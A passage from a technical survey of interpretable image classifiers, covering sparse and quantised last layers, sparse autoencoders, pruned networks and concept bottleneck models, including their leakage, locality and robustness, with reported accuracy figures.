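The weights in an SLDD-Model can be any size, so two classes may use the same feature to different degrees. *Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) allows only the weights +*c*, 0 and −*c*. It keeps the largest weights, five per class on average, and gives them all the same size, *c*. It then retrains the backbone, fits the weights again and repeats the cycle several times.

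This helped with misleading backgrounds. TravelingBirds is a version of CUB in which each species has a typical background during training but not in the test. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 39.4% of the test photographs correctly, the SLDD-Model 64.1% and Q-SENN 67.3%. Norrenbrock and colleagues think that a model with so few features lacks the capacity to learn every accidental association. Q-SENN's improvement over the SLDD-Model comes from the repeated fitting, since its accuracy was 63.9% without it. Restricting the weights to three values lowered accuracy on this test from 70.0% to 67.3%. Q-SENN was far more accurate on ordinary CUB photographs, at 85.9%, so its features still depend partly on the background.

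Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *QPM*, simplify the weights further. Every weight is 0 or 1, and each class has exactly five features, so its logit is just the sum of five numbers. QPM also chooses the features and assigns them to classes in one calculation. Let *s*ᵈ be 1 if feature *d* is in the pool, and *w*ᶜᵈ be 1 if class *c* uses it. The calculation looks for the values that maximise

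*Z* = Σ *a*ᶜᵈ*w*ᶜᵈ*s*ᵈ − Σ *r*ᵈᵉ*s*ᵈ*s*ᵉ + Σ *b*ᵈ*s*ᵈ

Here *a*ᶜᵈ is the correlation between feature *d* and class *c* in the training images, *r*ᵈᵉ measures how similar features *d* and *e* are, and *b*ᵈ is higher for features that respond in a small area. The best solution therefore has informative features that differ from one another and are easy to locate. The problem is a quadratic program because the unknowns are multiplied in pairs, and the model is named after it. No two classes may have the same five features, but there are more than two million ways to choose five features from 50. Standard software usually needs less than four hours for the birds and about eleven for ImageNet. It relaxes some of the constraints to do this, and the result is within about 1% of the best possible *Z*.

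A reader can compare two classes in QPM by looking up which features they don't share. In one trained model, the Rottweiler and the Doberman share four features and differ only in one that responds to the head. The model labelled a photograph of a Doberman with its head out of view as a Rottweiler. A reader who had compared the two classes' features could have predicted that mistake without running the network.

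Such pairs are rare in QPM, so *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) requires many similar classes to share all but one of their features. The model can also answer with a group of classes. One version with three features per class distinguishes the bronzed cowbird from the shiny cowbird by its red eye. In a photograph where the eye was pale and hard to see, that feature was barely active, so the model returned a group of black birds that shared the features it had clearly detected.

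A user can choose how often the group has to contain the right species. When this was set to 88% of photographs, CHiQPM's groups contained 1.22 species on average, against 1.16 for a standard method that ignores the features. At 95%, the averages were 9.05 and 2.41. Groups built from shared features are easy to explain, but they become large when the user wants near certainty.

Norrenbrock and colleagues also compared the whole family of models with a ResNet-50 backbone. They prepared the images differently than in *Take 5*, so the figures for the SLDD-Model do not match the earlier ones.

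| Model | Weights in the last layer | CUB | Stanford Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | any value, 2,048 per class | 86.6% | 92.1% | 76.1% |
| SLDD-Model | any value, about 5 per class | 84.5% | 91.1% | 72.7% |
| Q-SENN | +*c* or −*c*, about 5 per class | 84.7% | 91.5% | 74.3% |
| QPM | 1, exactly 5 per class | 85.1% | 91.8% | 74.2% |
| CHiQPM | 1, exactly 5 per class | 85.3% | 91.9% | 75.3% |

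Accuracy mostly rose as the weights became simpler. The later models also have better ways of choosing and training features, so the table doesn't show that simple weights improve accuracy, but they evidently reduce it very little. All four models were more accurate on CUB than PIP-Net's scoring sheet.

All these models retrain the backbone, which takes a lot of compute for the largest networks. *DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) leaves it unchanged. It uses DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images, and trains only a small network that converts DINOv2's patch features into QPM's 50 features. It was more accurate than the usual linear classifier on DINOv2's features. Each of the 50 features has a map, but the maps can be misleading because DINOv2 can store information about the whole image in patches with little content, such as plain sky. A feature that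 is active there may have nothing to do with the sky. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore prefer a version of DINOv2 with registers, extra storage slots that don't belong to any patch.

### When one feature means several things

A list of five features explains little if each has several meanings. One feature in a QPM for birds responded both to white seabirds, such as gulls, and to sparrows. If a reader learns only that this feature was active, they don't know whether the network detected a seabird or a sparrow.

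A common cause of such mixed responses is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction across several units. Two units can hold three features, for example, if the features point in three evenly spaced directions:

*d*₁ = (1, 0), *d*₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), *d*₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first unit responds to all three features, so it is polysemantic. The network can still separate the features by multiplying the two units' values by the matching numbers in each feature's direction and adding the products. If only the second feature is present, the results are −0.5, 1 and −0.5. Setting the negative results to zero leaves only the second feature, at full strength. If the second and third features are present together, the units hold (−1, 0), and the results are −1, 0.5 and 0.5. The network still recovers the right two features, but at half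 strength. Superposition therefore works well as long as few features are active at once.

QPM's last layer can't decode features stored this way, because that would require negative and fractional weights, and QPM's weights are all zero or one. *MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that QPM's features still have several meanings. Training rewards a feature for being active whenever any of its 20 or so species appears. If those species share no single trait, the feature can respond to one trait *or* another.

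To count the meanings, Norrenbrock and colleagues took the training images that activate a feature and recorded which units in earlier layers were active for each image. They compressed each record to a single number and clustered the numbers. On average they found 2.6 clusters per feature for birds, 2.4 for cars and 4.9 for ImageNet, where each feature is used for 100 classes. The exact numbers are uncertain, because other ways of clustering that worked about as well gave between 2.4 and 4.3 for birds. As a check, they trained QPMs on birds and cars together. Many features were used for both, and the clusters separated the birds from the cars perfectly.

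Features generally had more meanings when each one was used for more classes, so a smaller pool gives the reader fewer features to learn but makes each more ambiguous. These results are therefore compatible with Cammarata's finding that nearly all units in the last layer of an improved InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, since his network was not limited to 50 features for 1,000 classes.

MonoQPM splits each feature into its separate meanings and connects each class only to the meanings that fit it. This leaves the top answer unchanged but lowers the logits of unlikely classes. On ImageNet, groups of classes that contain the right class 88% of the time shrink to 66% of their former size. The split is less useful for explaining the top answer, because MonoQPM selects the meaning that belongs to whichever of the feature's classes has the highest logit. If the network wrongly gives sparrow a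 higher logit than gull, MonoQPM will report the sparrow meaning. The reported meaning depends on the answer, so it isn't independent evidence for it.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder takes the opposite approach to a small pool, since its dictionary has many more entries than the network has features. For the list of features *x* at one place in an image, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, compute

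*f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

*x̂* = *W*ᵈ*f* + *b*

The first line is the encoder, which computes how active each dictionary entry is. The second is the decoder, which adds up the active entries' directions to reconstruct *x*. *W*ₑ and *W*ᵈ are matrices of weights, and *b* and *c* are fixed offsets. Training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ|*fᵢ*|

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most entries at zero. In the two-unit example, a dictionary with entries *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃ would give each feature its own number. If the encoder uses the same directions, a single active feature is reconstructed exactly, but two features active together come out at half strength, so (−1, 0) becomes (−0.5, 0).

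Stevens and colleagues trained dictionaries of 24,576 entries on CLIP and DINOv2. One CLIP entry responds to views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement at Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. Another responds to crashes, both in photographs of cars and planes and in cartoons. The closest match for Brazil in DINOv2's dictionary also responded to some Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most showed lamps. Stevens and colleagues conclude that CLIP learned about countries from its training captions. That is plausible, but they compared the models by searching for examples, which can easily miss an entry.

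Pictures that activate a dictionary entry don't prove that the classifier uses it. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on a ConvNeXt that identifies 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. The network's last feature maps have 7 by 7 positions with 768 numbers each, and the autoencoder's dictionary has 8,192 entries. Sharma chose eight entries that seemed to have a recognisable theme, such as landing gear, cabin windows or the struts between a biplane's wings. None responded only to its theme. The landing-gear entry also responded to engines, and all 50 of its strongest examples were Boeing 737s.

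For each entry, Sharma took the 50 places where it was most active and tried two kinds of removal. One blurred the photograph around each place, and the other set the entry to zero inside the network.

| What was removed | Average fall in the correct logit | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 positions around the entry's strongest response, blurred | 4.50 | 22.0% |
| 3 by 3 positions around a random place, blurred | 1.07 | 4.5% |
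| The entry, set to zero everywhere in the image | 0.10 | 0% |
| A random entry, set to zero everywhere | 0.00 | 0% |

The entries clearly mark parts of the picture that matter. But a block of 3 by 3 positions is almost a fifth of the image, and blurring it affects much more than one entry. The classifier seems to spread its evidence over many entries, so the others are enough when one is removed. Sharma notes that removing entries one at a time may therefore understate the importance of landing gear as a whole. Still, someone who saw only the pictures for this entry would probably overestimate its effect on the answer. Stevens and colleagues did change the predicted species by modifying entries for bird markings, so the effect of a single entry evidently varies. Eight entries chosen by hand are also little evidence about the other 8,184.

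### A layer the model must use, or a description fitted later

QPM and Sharma's autoencoder both give the reader a short list of active features, but the lists have different standing. QPM's five features add up to the logit, and nothing else enters the sum. An autoencoder fitted to a finished classifier only approximates what the classifier uses:

*x* = *x̂* + *e*

The later layers receive *x*, which includes the remainder *e* that the dictionary does not capture. When Stevens and colleagues edit an entry, they add *e* back unchanged before the network continues, so that the edit doesn't disturb anything else. Any contribution *e* makes to the answer remains unexplained.

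Sharma's dictionary accounts for 99.78% of the variance in the features, but the classifier may depend on small differences that the dictionary misses. A better test is to give the later layers only the reconstruction *x̂* and see whether the predictions change. FaCT, the B-cos network with a built-in dictionary, always passes only *x̂* to its later layers, so the remainder can't affect its predictions.

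A layer that the model must use also has a drawback, because building it usually means training a different network. QPM's five features can't show why the original ResNet-50 gave a particular answer, whereas a fitted dictionary describes the existing network. In both cases the backbone that computes the features still has millions of weights, and each feature may depend on the whole image.

### Networks with few weights

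Every layer of a network can also have sparse weights. For example, an MNIST network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 32 units and ten outputs has 26,432 weights, not counting its fixed offsets, and classifies more than 95% of the test digits correctly. Pruning deletes most of the weights, resets the rest to their starting values and trains them again. With 539 weights left, the network still classifies 90.5% of the digits correctly.

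The whole calculation is now small enough to draw as a graph, but the graph has 963 nodes and 1,173 connections, and it is hard to learn anything from it. Most of the connections run from the pixels to the first hidden layer. Each unit in that layer weights the pixels as a logit in the linear digit classifier does, so a person can view its weights as a picture, however many there are. Pruning only the later layers, but more heavily, leaves 95% of the weights and gives an accuracy of 93.5%. The number of weights is a poor measure of readability, since this network is much easier to follow than the sparser one. The calculation for each digit fits into one small diagram below the pictures.

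The diagrams show that a drawing of a 1 doesn't count as a 0 because one of the pictures detects ink in the middle. They also show that the logit for 2 never changes, so the network outputs 2 whenever the other nine logits are low enough. Ink near the bottom edge counts against a 1 and helps to separate it from a 7, probably because MNIST centres each drawing by its centre of mass. A 7 has most of its ink at the top, so its foot reaches further down than a 1 can. The network uses this side effect of how the images were prepared, which few people would give as a reason.

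The method works badly for convolutional networks, because each remaining weight applies at every position in the image. In one small example, heavy pruning reduced accuracy to 80%, and the graph for the digit 7 alone still had 1,659 nodes.

Researchers at OpenAI measured the trade-off on language models in 2025. They trained transformers in which most weights throughout the network are zero, and looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected units, that could do a simple task such as closing a quotation with the right kind of mark. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. For a model of a given size, fewer non-zero weights meant smaller circuits but worse predictions, while larger models could have both smaller circuits and better predictions. They had not managed to keep the circuits readable in models with more than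 tens of millions of non-zero weights.

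## Concept bottleneck models: words in place of pixels

De Fauw and colleagues' tissue map shows a clinician both the name of a finding and its place in the eye. The intermediate representation in a concept bottleneck model is a list of named attributes with a score for each, such as "bone spur: 0.9", but no positions in the image. The model computes its answer from those scores alone. If the names are right, readers don't have to work out what each entry responds to, as they do with the SLDD-Model's 50 features.

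### Two stages and three ways to train them

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) showed how to turn almost any image network into a concept bottleneck model by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and training those units to match human-supplied concept labels. The first stage, *f*, predicts the concepts from the image, *r* = *f*(*x*), and the second stage, *g*, predicts the answer from the concepts, *y* = *g*(*r*).

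"Concept Bottleneck Models" tested the approach on two tasks. The first was to grade arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays on a four-level scale, using ten signs that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint. The second was to identify bird species in the CUB dataset, using 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the bird has a black wing.

Let *C* be the penalty for wrong concepts, *E* the penalty for wrong answers and *c* the true concept labels. In independent training, *f* minimises *C*(*f*(*x*), *c*) and *g* minimises *E*(*g*(*c*), *y*), so *g* learns only from correct concepts. In sequential training, *f* learns in the same way, but *g* then learns from *f*'s predictions, mistakes included. Joint training adjusts both stages at once to minimise

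*E*(*g*(*f*(*x*)), *y*) + *λC*(*f*(*x*), *c*)

With *λ* close to 0, this amounts to training an ordinary network. The knee error in the table is the root mean square error, measured in grades. The ordinary network doesn't predict attributes, so its figure for attributes comes from a linear classifier fitted to its features after training.

| Training | Species correct | Bird attributes correct | Error in knee grade |
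|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76.0% | 96.6% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 75.7% | 96.6% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 80.1% | 96.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 82.5% | 90.7% | 0.441 |

Using concepts did not reduce accuracy on the knee task. On the bird task, joint training lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, and the other two methods each lowered it by more than 6.

Concept bottleneck models are attractive mainly because people can correct them. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the X-ray can set that score to 0 and run *g* again. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, accuracy rose well above the ordinary network's. A network that learned the attributes only as a side task was more accurate on birds, at 83.8%. But correcting its attributes doesn't change the species it predicts, because it doesn't use them to make that prediction.

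Words can also describe what is absent from an image. For example, "no bone spur" is a useful reason for a low grade, but it is hard to mark on an X-ray.

The original bird annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote within each species. If most photographs of crows had the label "black wings", every photograph of a crow got it, including those where the wings are out of view. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) notes that all training images of a species share the same concepts, whereas two knees with the same grade can have different ones. A network that recognises a crow by its beak can get all 112 attributes right without using the wings, so 97% accuracy on attributes is poor evidence that the network detects each attribute in the image.

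### Concepts without human labels

Few image collections come with attribute labels, so later models get their concepts from language models and from CLIP, which learned from images with captions. *Show and Tell* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2025) describes the usual method. A GPT model lists the most important features for recognising each class, the things commonly seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. Software then removes phrases that are too long, too similar to each other or to a class name, or absent from the training images. This leaves 370 concepts for CUB and 4,741 for ImageNet.

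CLIP then scores how well each phrase fits each training image. A new linear layer learns to reproduce these scores from the features of an existing classifier. Finally, glm-saga, which also fits the SLDD-Model, connects each class to a few concepts. This label-free model reaches 74.3% accuracy on CUB, compared with 76.0% for the same classifier with a sparse last layer and no concepts.

The names are less reliable than human labels. In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o whether the concepts that contributed most to a label-free model's decisions about birds were present in the photographs. It judged that only 45% were. GPT-4o makes mistakes too, but probably not enough to explain such a low figure.

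Another approach is to describe CLIP's numbers for an image as a sum of the numbers for a few concepts. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, point out that the concepts chosen for a photograph of a cat can include "vehicle". They arrange the concepts in a tree and accept only explanations that follow one path down it, such as animal, mammal, cat. Each step stands for what distinguishes a category from its parent, so the step from "bear" to "polar bear" might stand for white fur. They report that their method finds the right concepts more often than methods without the tree.

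Researchers can also derive concepts from what a classifier has already learned. MIT's *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* (2026) describes a method in which a sparse autoencoder extracts features from a trained classifier, and a language model that accepts images puts them into words. The language model then labels the training images with these concepts, and a new concept layer learns from the labels.

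### Leakage

Concept scores can carry information about the class beyond what the concepts' names describe. Researchers call this leakage, and it is a form of encoding, like the position of the visible pixel in L2X's masks. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of a classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so their presence doesn't distinguish the two animals. But the scores are probabilities, so the first stage can encode the difference by scoring fur slightly higher than tail for cats, and the reverse for dogs.

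Suppose a cat scores 0.98 for fur and 0.96 for tail, and a dog scores 0.96 for fur and 0.98 for tail. If *g* computes 200 × (fur − tail), it gives 4 for the cat and −4 for the dog, or about 98% confidence for each. A reader who sees the two high scores learns only that the animal has fur and a tail.

Joint training favors this code. Compared with scoring both concepts at 0.98, the code raises the concept penalty by about 0.02 but lowers the penalty for wrong answers from 0.69, the value for guessing between two classes, to about 0.02. Koh and colleagues set *λ* to 0.01 for the birds, which would make the increase in the concept penalty a hundred times smaller.

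Sequential training can leak information too. The first stage's training doesn't reward encoding the class in its probabilities, but they may still differ slightly between cats and dogs, and *g* can learn to use the difference. In independent training, *g* is trained only on zeros and ones, so it doesn't learn to use small differences between probabilities.

Leakage also means that an accurate correction can cause a wrong answer. If someone looks at the cat, confirms that it has a tail and sets the tail score to 1, the fur score minus the tail score becomes −0.02. The correction erases the information encoded in that difference, so the model answers "dog".

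One remedy is to pass only a yes or no for each concept to the second stage. Such "hard" models tend to be less accurate, and Havasi and colleagues address two reasons. First, the models usually predict each concept separately, so if an animal has either fur or scales and the image leaves both equally likely, they will predict both or neither half the time. Havasi and colleagues instead predict each concept from the image and the concepts already predicted. Second, the list of concepts may lack something that the answer depends on, so they let the model learn extra yes-or-no concepts without names. Information can then bypass the named concepts again, but a user who needs a complete explanation can average out the unnamed ones.

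To measure how much the named concepts leave out, Havasi and colleagues define a completeness score:

completeness = *I*(*y*; *c*) / *I*(*y*; *c*, *x*)

*I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The score is 1 if the concepts contain all the information the image has about the class. It is 0 for cats and dogs described by fur and tail. If the two animals are equally common, any accuracy above 50% must then come from leakage. Another test, the oracle impurity score, measures how well the score for one concept predicts an unrelated concept.

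Long concept lists leak information beyond the concepts they name, even if nothing in training rewards encoding it. The label-free model for ImageNet computes 4,741 concept scores as weighted sums of ResNet-50's 2,048 features. Because there are more scores than features, a last layer with unrestricted weights can generally recover the original features, whatever the scores are called, and classify images just as an ordinary ResNet-50 would.

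Researchers therefore limit the number of effective concepts, which is the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight per class. A common limit is five, as in the SLDD-Model. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for VLG-CBM, a label-free model that uses an object detector to check which concepts are present in its training images. VLG-CBM's accuracy on CUB was 75.79% with five effective concepts and averaged 75.82% over limits from five to 30, so the strict limit barely reduced accuracy.

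The method MIT describes limits each prediction to five concepts. Such a limit leaves less room for a code but doesn't rule one out, since the code for cats and dogs needs only two concepts. The lead author, Antonio De Santis, acknowledges that ordinary networks are still more accurate, and the team plans further work on leakage.

### When a concept depends on the wrong part of the image

A concept score can be free of leakage and still come from the wrong part of the image. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) defines the local region *L*ⱼ(*x*) of concept *j* as a smallest set of pixels in image *x* that fully determines whether the concept is present. For "black tail", the local region is the tail. A model respects locality if changes outside this region leave the concept's score the same. Unlike the region in locality of dependence,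 which must be known in advance, the local region moves with the bird. If a concept concerns the whole scene, its local region is the whole image, so the model can't violate locality.

Raman and colleagues measure violations in three ways. Here *f*ⱼ(*x*) is the score of concept *j*, and each measure is an average over concepts.

- Locality leakage is the largest possible value of |*f*ⱼ(*x*′) − *f*ⱼ(*x*)| when *x*′ can be any image that matches *x* inside *L*ⱼ(*x*). Despite its name, it has nothing to do with information about the class.
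- Locality intervention is the largest value of the same difference when *x*′ must be a real image from the data in which concept *j* has the same true value.
- Locality masking compares two changes in *f*ⱼ, one from covering the concept's own region and one from covering the region of another concept that doesn't overlap it. The first should be large and the second small.

The leakage measure can involve images that would never occur in practice. The intervention measure avoids this but doesn't hold the local region fixed, so it also counts ordinary mistakes about the region. Masking requires only the position of each concept.

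Raman and colleagues began with artificial images of up to eight shapes, each a triangle or a square. The concepts were statements such as "the left shape is a square". The shapes were independent, so a network could not use one to help predict another. Networks of three to seven layers all reached perfect accuracy, but all had locality leakage of at least 0.4, and with seven layers it was above 0.9. Deeper convolutional networks still leaked more when the receptive field or the number of weights was held constant. Stopping training early, penalising large weights and training on adversarial images all failed to reduce leakage to a low level without hurting accuracy.

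Those figures describe the worst case. When Raman and colleagues simply covered shapes, the seven-layer network did much better, as the table shows. In each cell, the left number is the change from covering the concept's own region, and the right number is the change from covering another concept's region. Concept embedding models represent each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single number, and probabilistic models use a probability distribution over such lists. COCO contains images of everyday scenes, and its concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons.

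| Model | Artificial shapes | CUB | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.500 / 0.052 | 0.113 / 0.107 | 0.144 / 0.095 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.380 / 0.355 | 0.035 / 0.034 | 0.024 / 0.020 |
| Probabilistic model | 0.384 / 0.329 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.024 / 0.008 |
| Label-free model | – | 0.053 / 0.052 | – |

In the bird images, which part was covered made little difference. With the tail hidden, the basic model still predicted the tail's colour, apparently from the head or body. Raman and colleagues recommend the embedding and probabilistic models because their locality leakage on the artificial shapes was lower, at 0.72 and 0.64 against 1.00. But when shapes were masked, covering an irrelevant shape changed these models' scores almost as much as covering the relevant one.

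Correlated concepts make this behaviour pay. Raman and colleagues prove a bound for a concept that the model predicts only from other concepts it already knows. Suppose *s* of these each give a clue that is right with probability at least 1 − *α*, and each clue is available in at least a share *β* of images. A predictor that never looks at the concept's own region can then have an error of at most

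*α* + (1 − *β*)ˢ

If the clues are independent, the second term is the chance that none is available. With *α* = 0.05, *β* = 0.5 and five clues, the error is at most about 8%. CUB has many clues because the species determines every attribute.

More varied training data helps. When the training set contained half the original combinations of concepts, locality intervention fell to 0.06 on the artificial shapes and 0.14 on CUB and COCO.

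Raman and colleagues distinguish locality leakage from leakage of class information, and their experiments support the distinction. Researchers add a direct connection from the image to the answer to counter class leakage, but in the deeper networks locality leakage stayed near 1 even with this connection. The impurity scores also failed to distinguish networks with high locality leakage from those with low. A hard model that infers the tail's colour from the head violates locality without leaking class information. Conversely, the code for cats and dogs, which does leak class information, could respect locality by depending only on pixels that show fur and a tail.

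A reader can compare the list of attributes with the photograph and confirm that the tail is black, but can't see whether the model used the tail to compute the score. If the model used the head instead, the attribute will be correct as long as heads and tails go together, but wrong for a bird with an unusual tail, where it would have been most useful.

### Tying words to places

Benou and Riklin Raviv built SALF-CBM, a model that maps where each concept appears in an image. To make maps for training, they draw a red circle on each training image at 49 positions in turn, which makes CLIP focus on the circled area, and record how well each concept's phrase matches that area. A new layer learns to predict these maps from an existing classifier's features. The model pools each map into one score, and a sparse last layer computes the class from the scores. The table compares models with sparse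 last layers. Places365 is a dataset of scene images.

| Model | CUB | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 76.0% | 38.5% | 74.4% |
| Label-free model | 74.3% | 43.7% | 72.0% |
| SALF-CBM | 74.4% | 46.7% | 75.3% |

With an unrestricted last layer, SALF-CBM reached 76.3% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.1% for the original classifier. But 4,741 arbitrary sums of the features would probably do about as well, so we can learn little about the concepts from this result and more from the sparse results.

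Benou and Riklin Raviv tested the maps by using ImageNet's class names as concepts and comparing the maps with hand-drawn outlines. SALF-CBM labelled 76.9% of pixels correctly as object or background. FullGrad, the best of six post-hoc methods on this measure, labelled 73.0% correctly, and Grad-CAM labelled 71.3%. FullGrad had higher average precision than SALF-CBM. The test covered whole objects, so it doesn't show that a map for "black tail" would highlight the tail.

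SALF-CBM lets users edit a concept in one part of an image. The model labelled a photograph of traffic lights as a parking meter, and its maps showed mainly concepts related to signs where the lights were. When Benou and Riklin Raviv raised "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color" there, the label changed to "traffic light". A still photograph can't show the ability to change colour, so that concept must respond to something else associated with traffic lights.

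Jeon and colleagues train their locality-aware model, LCBM, to predict each concept from the part of the image that shows it. They cut the image into patches and use CLIP to find the concepts that best fit each patch. The model learns a prototype for each concept, a list of features typical of the patches that show it. An extra loss term trains the model to match each patch's influence on a concept's score to the patch's similarity to that concept's prototype.

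The table compares the models on CUB. "Part found" is how often the area Grad-CAM highlighted for a concept contained the marked position of the right body part. The last column is the share of a concept's score that remained after that part was blanked out.

| Model | Accuracy | Top concepts judged present | Part found | Score left after blanking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free model | 73.2% | 44.7% | 65.3% | 87.2% |
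| VLG-CBM | 76.5% | 68.2% | 53.8% | 90.4% |
| LCBM | 75.2% | 76.6% | 72.4% | 79.3% |

The gain was larger on car models, where LCBM found the part 71.6% of the time, compared with 38.3% for the label-free model. But blanking out a bird's part lowered LCBM's average score only from roughly 0.85 to 0.68. Since a score of 0.5 indicates neither presence nor absence, LCBM still tended to score the hidden part as present.

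Neither model restricts its receptive fields as a BagNet does, so a map that is bright at the tail may still depend partly on pixels at the head.

### Classifying from a caption

In the Caption Bottleneck Model, Cagliyan and colleagues replace the list of concepts with ordinary sentences. A language model that accepts images writes three to five descriptions of each photograph, and software replaces class and group names with a neutral term such as "the object". A second language model, RoBERTa, learns to predict the class from each description alone, and the system averages its logits across the descriptions. The model reaches 76.9% on CUB, 73.9% on ImageNet and 93.7% on photographs of food. On flowers it reaches 84.2%, well below the 94% to 98% of label-free models that use image features.

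The captions can be edited. For the 20 bird species the classifier misclassified most, Cagliyan and colleagues added one typical phrase for the correct species to each caption, and accuracy rose from 41.7% to 55.5%. Accuracy on Flowers and CIFAR-100 rose by 12 and 13 points. This shows that the classifier responds to the text, but not that the phrases were true of the particular photographs, because the method picks them by species.

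Cagliyan and colleagues call the design leakage-free by construction. The captioning model stays fixed, so training the classifier can't teach it to hide extra information in the captions, and the classifier never receives the image. But the captioning model may use characteristic phrases for birds it recognises, and RoBERTa can learn to associate those phrases with species. Maps of babies' blood vessels similarly carried information about race without any training to put it there. The captioning model may also recognise a species and mention the red eye it normally has, whether or not the eye is visible. Removing the species name from the text would not remove that detail.

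The final step is also harder to follow than a weighted sum, because RoBERTa is a deep network. To find out which phrases mattered, Cagliyan and colleagues delete them one at a time and measure how far the logit falls. This is a post-hoc explanation of a model that is otherwise faithful by construction.

### Keeping only the concepts a task needs

Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, choose concepts one at a time from the large dictionary of a sparse autoencoder. An ordinary classifier trained on the same backbone acts as a teacher. In each round, AnyBottle finds the images on which its current concepts reproduce the teacher's output worst. It then finds places in those images that affect the teacher's output but not the current concepts, and adds the dictionary entry active there that best accounts for the remaining difference. On a set of ten easy classes, the eleventh round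 added a concept for toothed chains, which helped the system recognise chainsaws.

During the last stage of training, the system randomly cuts off the end of the concept list, so the classifier learns to answer from any number of concepts. It can then stop as soon as its confidence is high enough. The classifier needed two concepts to pass 90% confidence on a photograph of a gorilla, and 14 to reach 95% on a difficult photograph of a polar bear.

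Across six image collections, AnyBottle selected 145 concepts on average and was 0.4 points less accurate than its teachers. Random selection used 231 concepts and was 2.1 points less accurate than the teachers. Classifying skin lesions was the hardest task, where AnyBottle needed 135 concepts to reach 90% of its final accuracy.

AnyBottle adds a concept to the list because it reduces disagreement with the teacher, whether or not it is a good reason for the answer. Stammer and colleagues warn that if the teacher relies on a shortcut, the bottleneck will reproduce it. For example, if a teacher detected collapsed lungs by their drainage tubes, AnyBottle would probably select a concept for tubes. A person can check a few dozen concepts much more easily than thousands and might notice the one for tubes, but only if it is named correctly. AnyBottle names its concepts last, using an AI agent that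 can edit images to test what each concept responds to. Stammer and colleagues leave checking these names to future work.

### Concepts on damaged images

In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) tested how noisy, blurred or partly covered images affect concepts. They built three concept models on the same fixed CLIP features. Two, a label-free and a post-hoc model, use concepts expressed in words. The third, DCBM, uses groups of similar image crops as concepts.

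At the most severe of five damage levels, the highest-ranked concept changed in 82% to 91% of ImageNet photographs and 89% to 100% of bird photographs, depending on the model. CLIP's features changed much less, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.7 between the clean and damaged versions of a photograph. The table gives accuracy on clean images before the slash and on images with medium damage after it.

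| Classifier on CLIP's features | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, no concepts | 79.7% / 56.7% | 81.4% / 59.1% |
| Label-free | 75.5% / 53.2% | 75.1% / 39.7% |
| Post-hoc | 72.0% / 49.7% | 77.7% / 50.8% |
| DCBM | 69.8% / 45.1% | 75.8% / 35.1% |

On ImageNet, damage lowered the scores of all four classifiers by 22 to 25 points, so the concept layer didn't make them noticeably more fragile. On the birds, the linear classifier lost 22 points and the concept models lost 27 to 41.

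Some concepts are much more stable than others. Zhang and colleagues measured how much each concept's score changed when images were damaged, removed the least stable concepts and retrained the last layer on clean images. Accuracy on damaged images rose by 0.7 to 1.3 points on ImageNet and by 1.8 to 9.5 points on the bird images. Keeping the same number of randomly chosen concepts never helped. The damage was artificial, and they did not test whether people noticed the changed explanations.

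DCBM labels a cockatoo an American egret in a photograph sprinkled with black and white pixels, although the bird is still easy to recognise. Concept models give the same kind of explanation for a wrong answer as for a correct one. A list of plausible attributes for the wrong bird looks like any other list, so a reader has to check each attribute against the photograph. De Fauw and colleagues' tissue maps, by contrast, looked wrong when the scanner was unfamiliar. Simple automatic checks can also miss the problem. The most severe image damage changed the overall size of DCBM's concept scores by less than 0.1%, but changed their order almost completely.

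## Which properties people can read, and whether they cost accuracy

Researchers need experiments on people to find out whether they can understand what a model displays, because they can't tell this from the model's design alone. Most of these experiments test one feature at a time. Participants learn from examples what the feature responds to, then have to apply this to a new image.

### Choosing between two images

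*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual test. Participants see the nine images that activate a unit most strongly and the nine that activate it least, then choose which of two new images also activates the unit strongly. Random guesses are correct 50% of the time.

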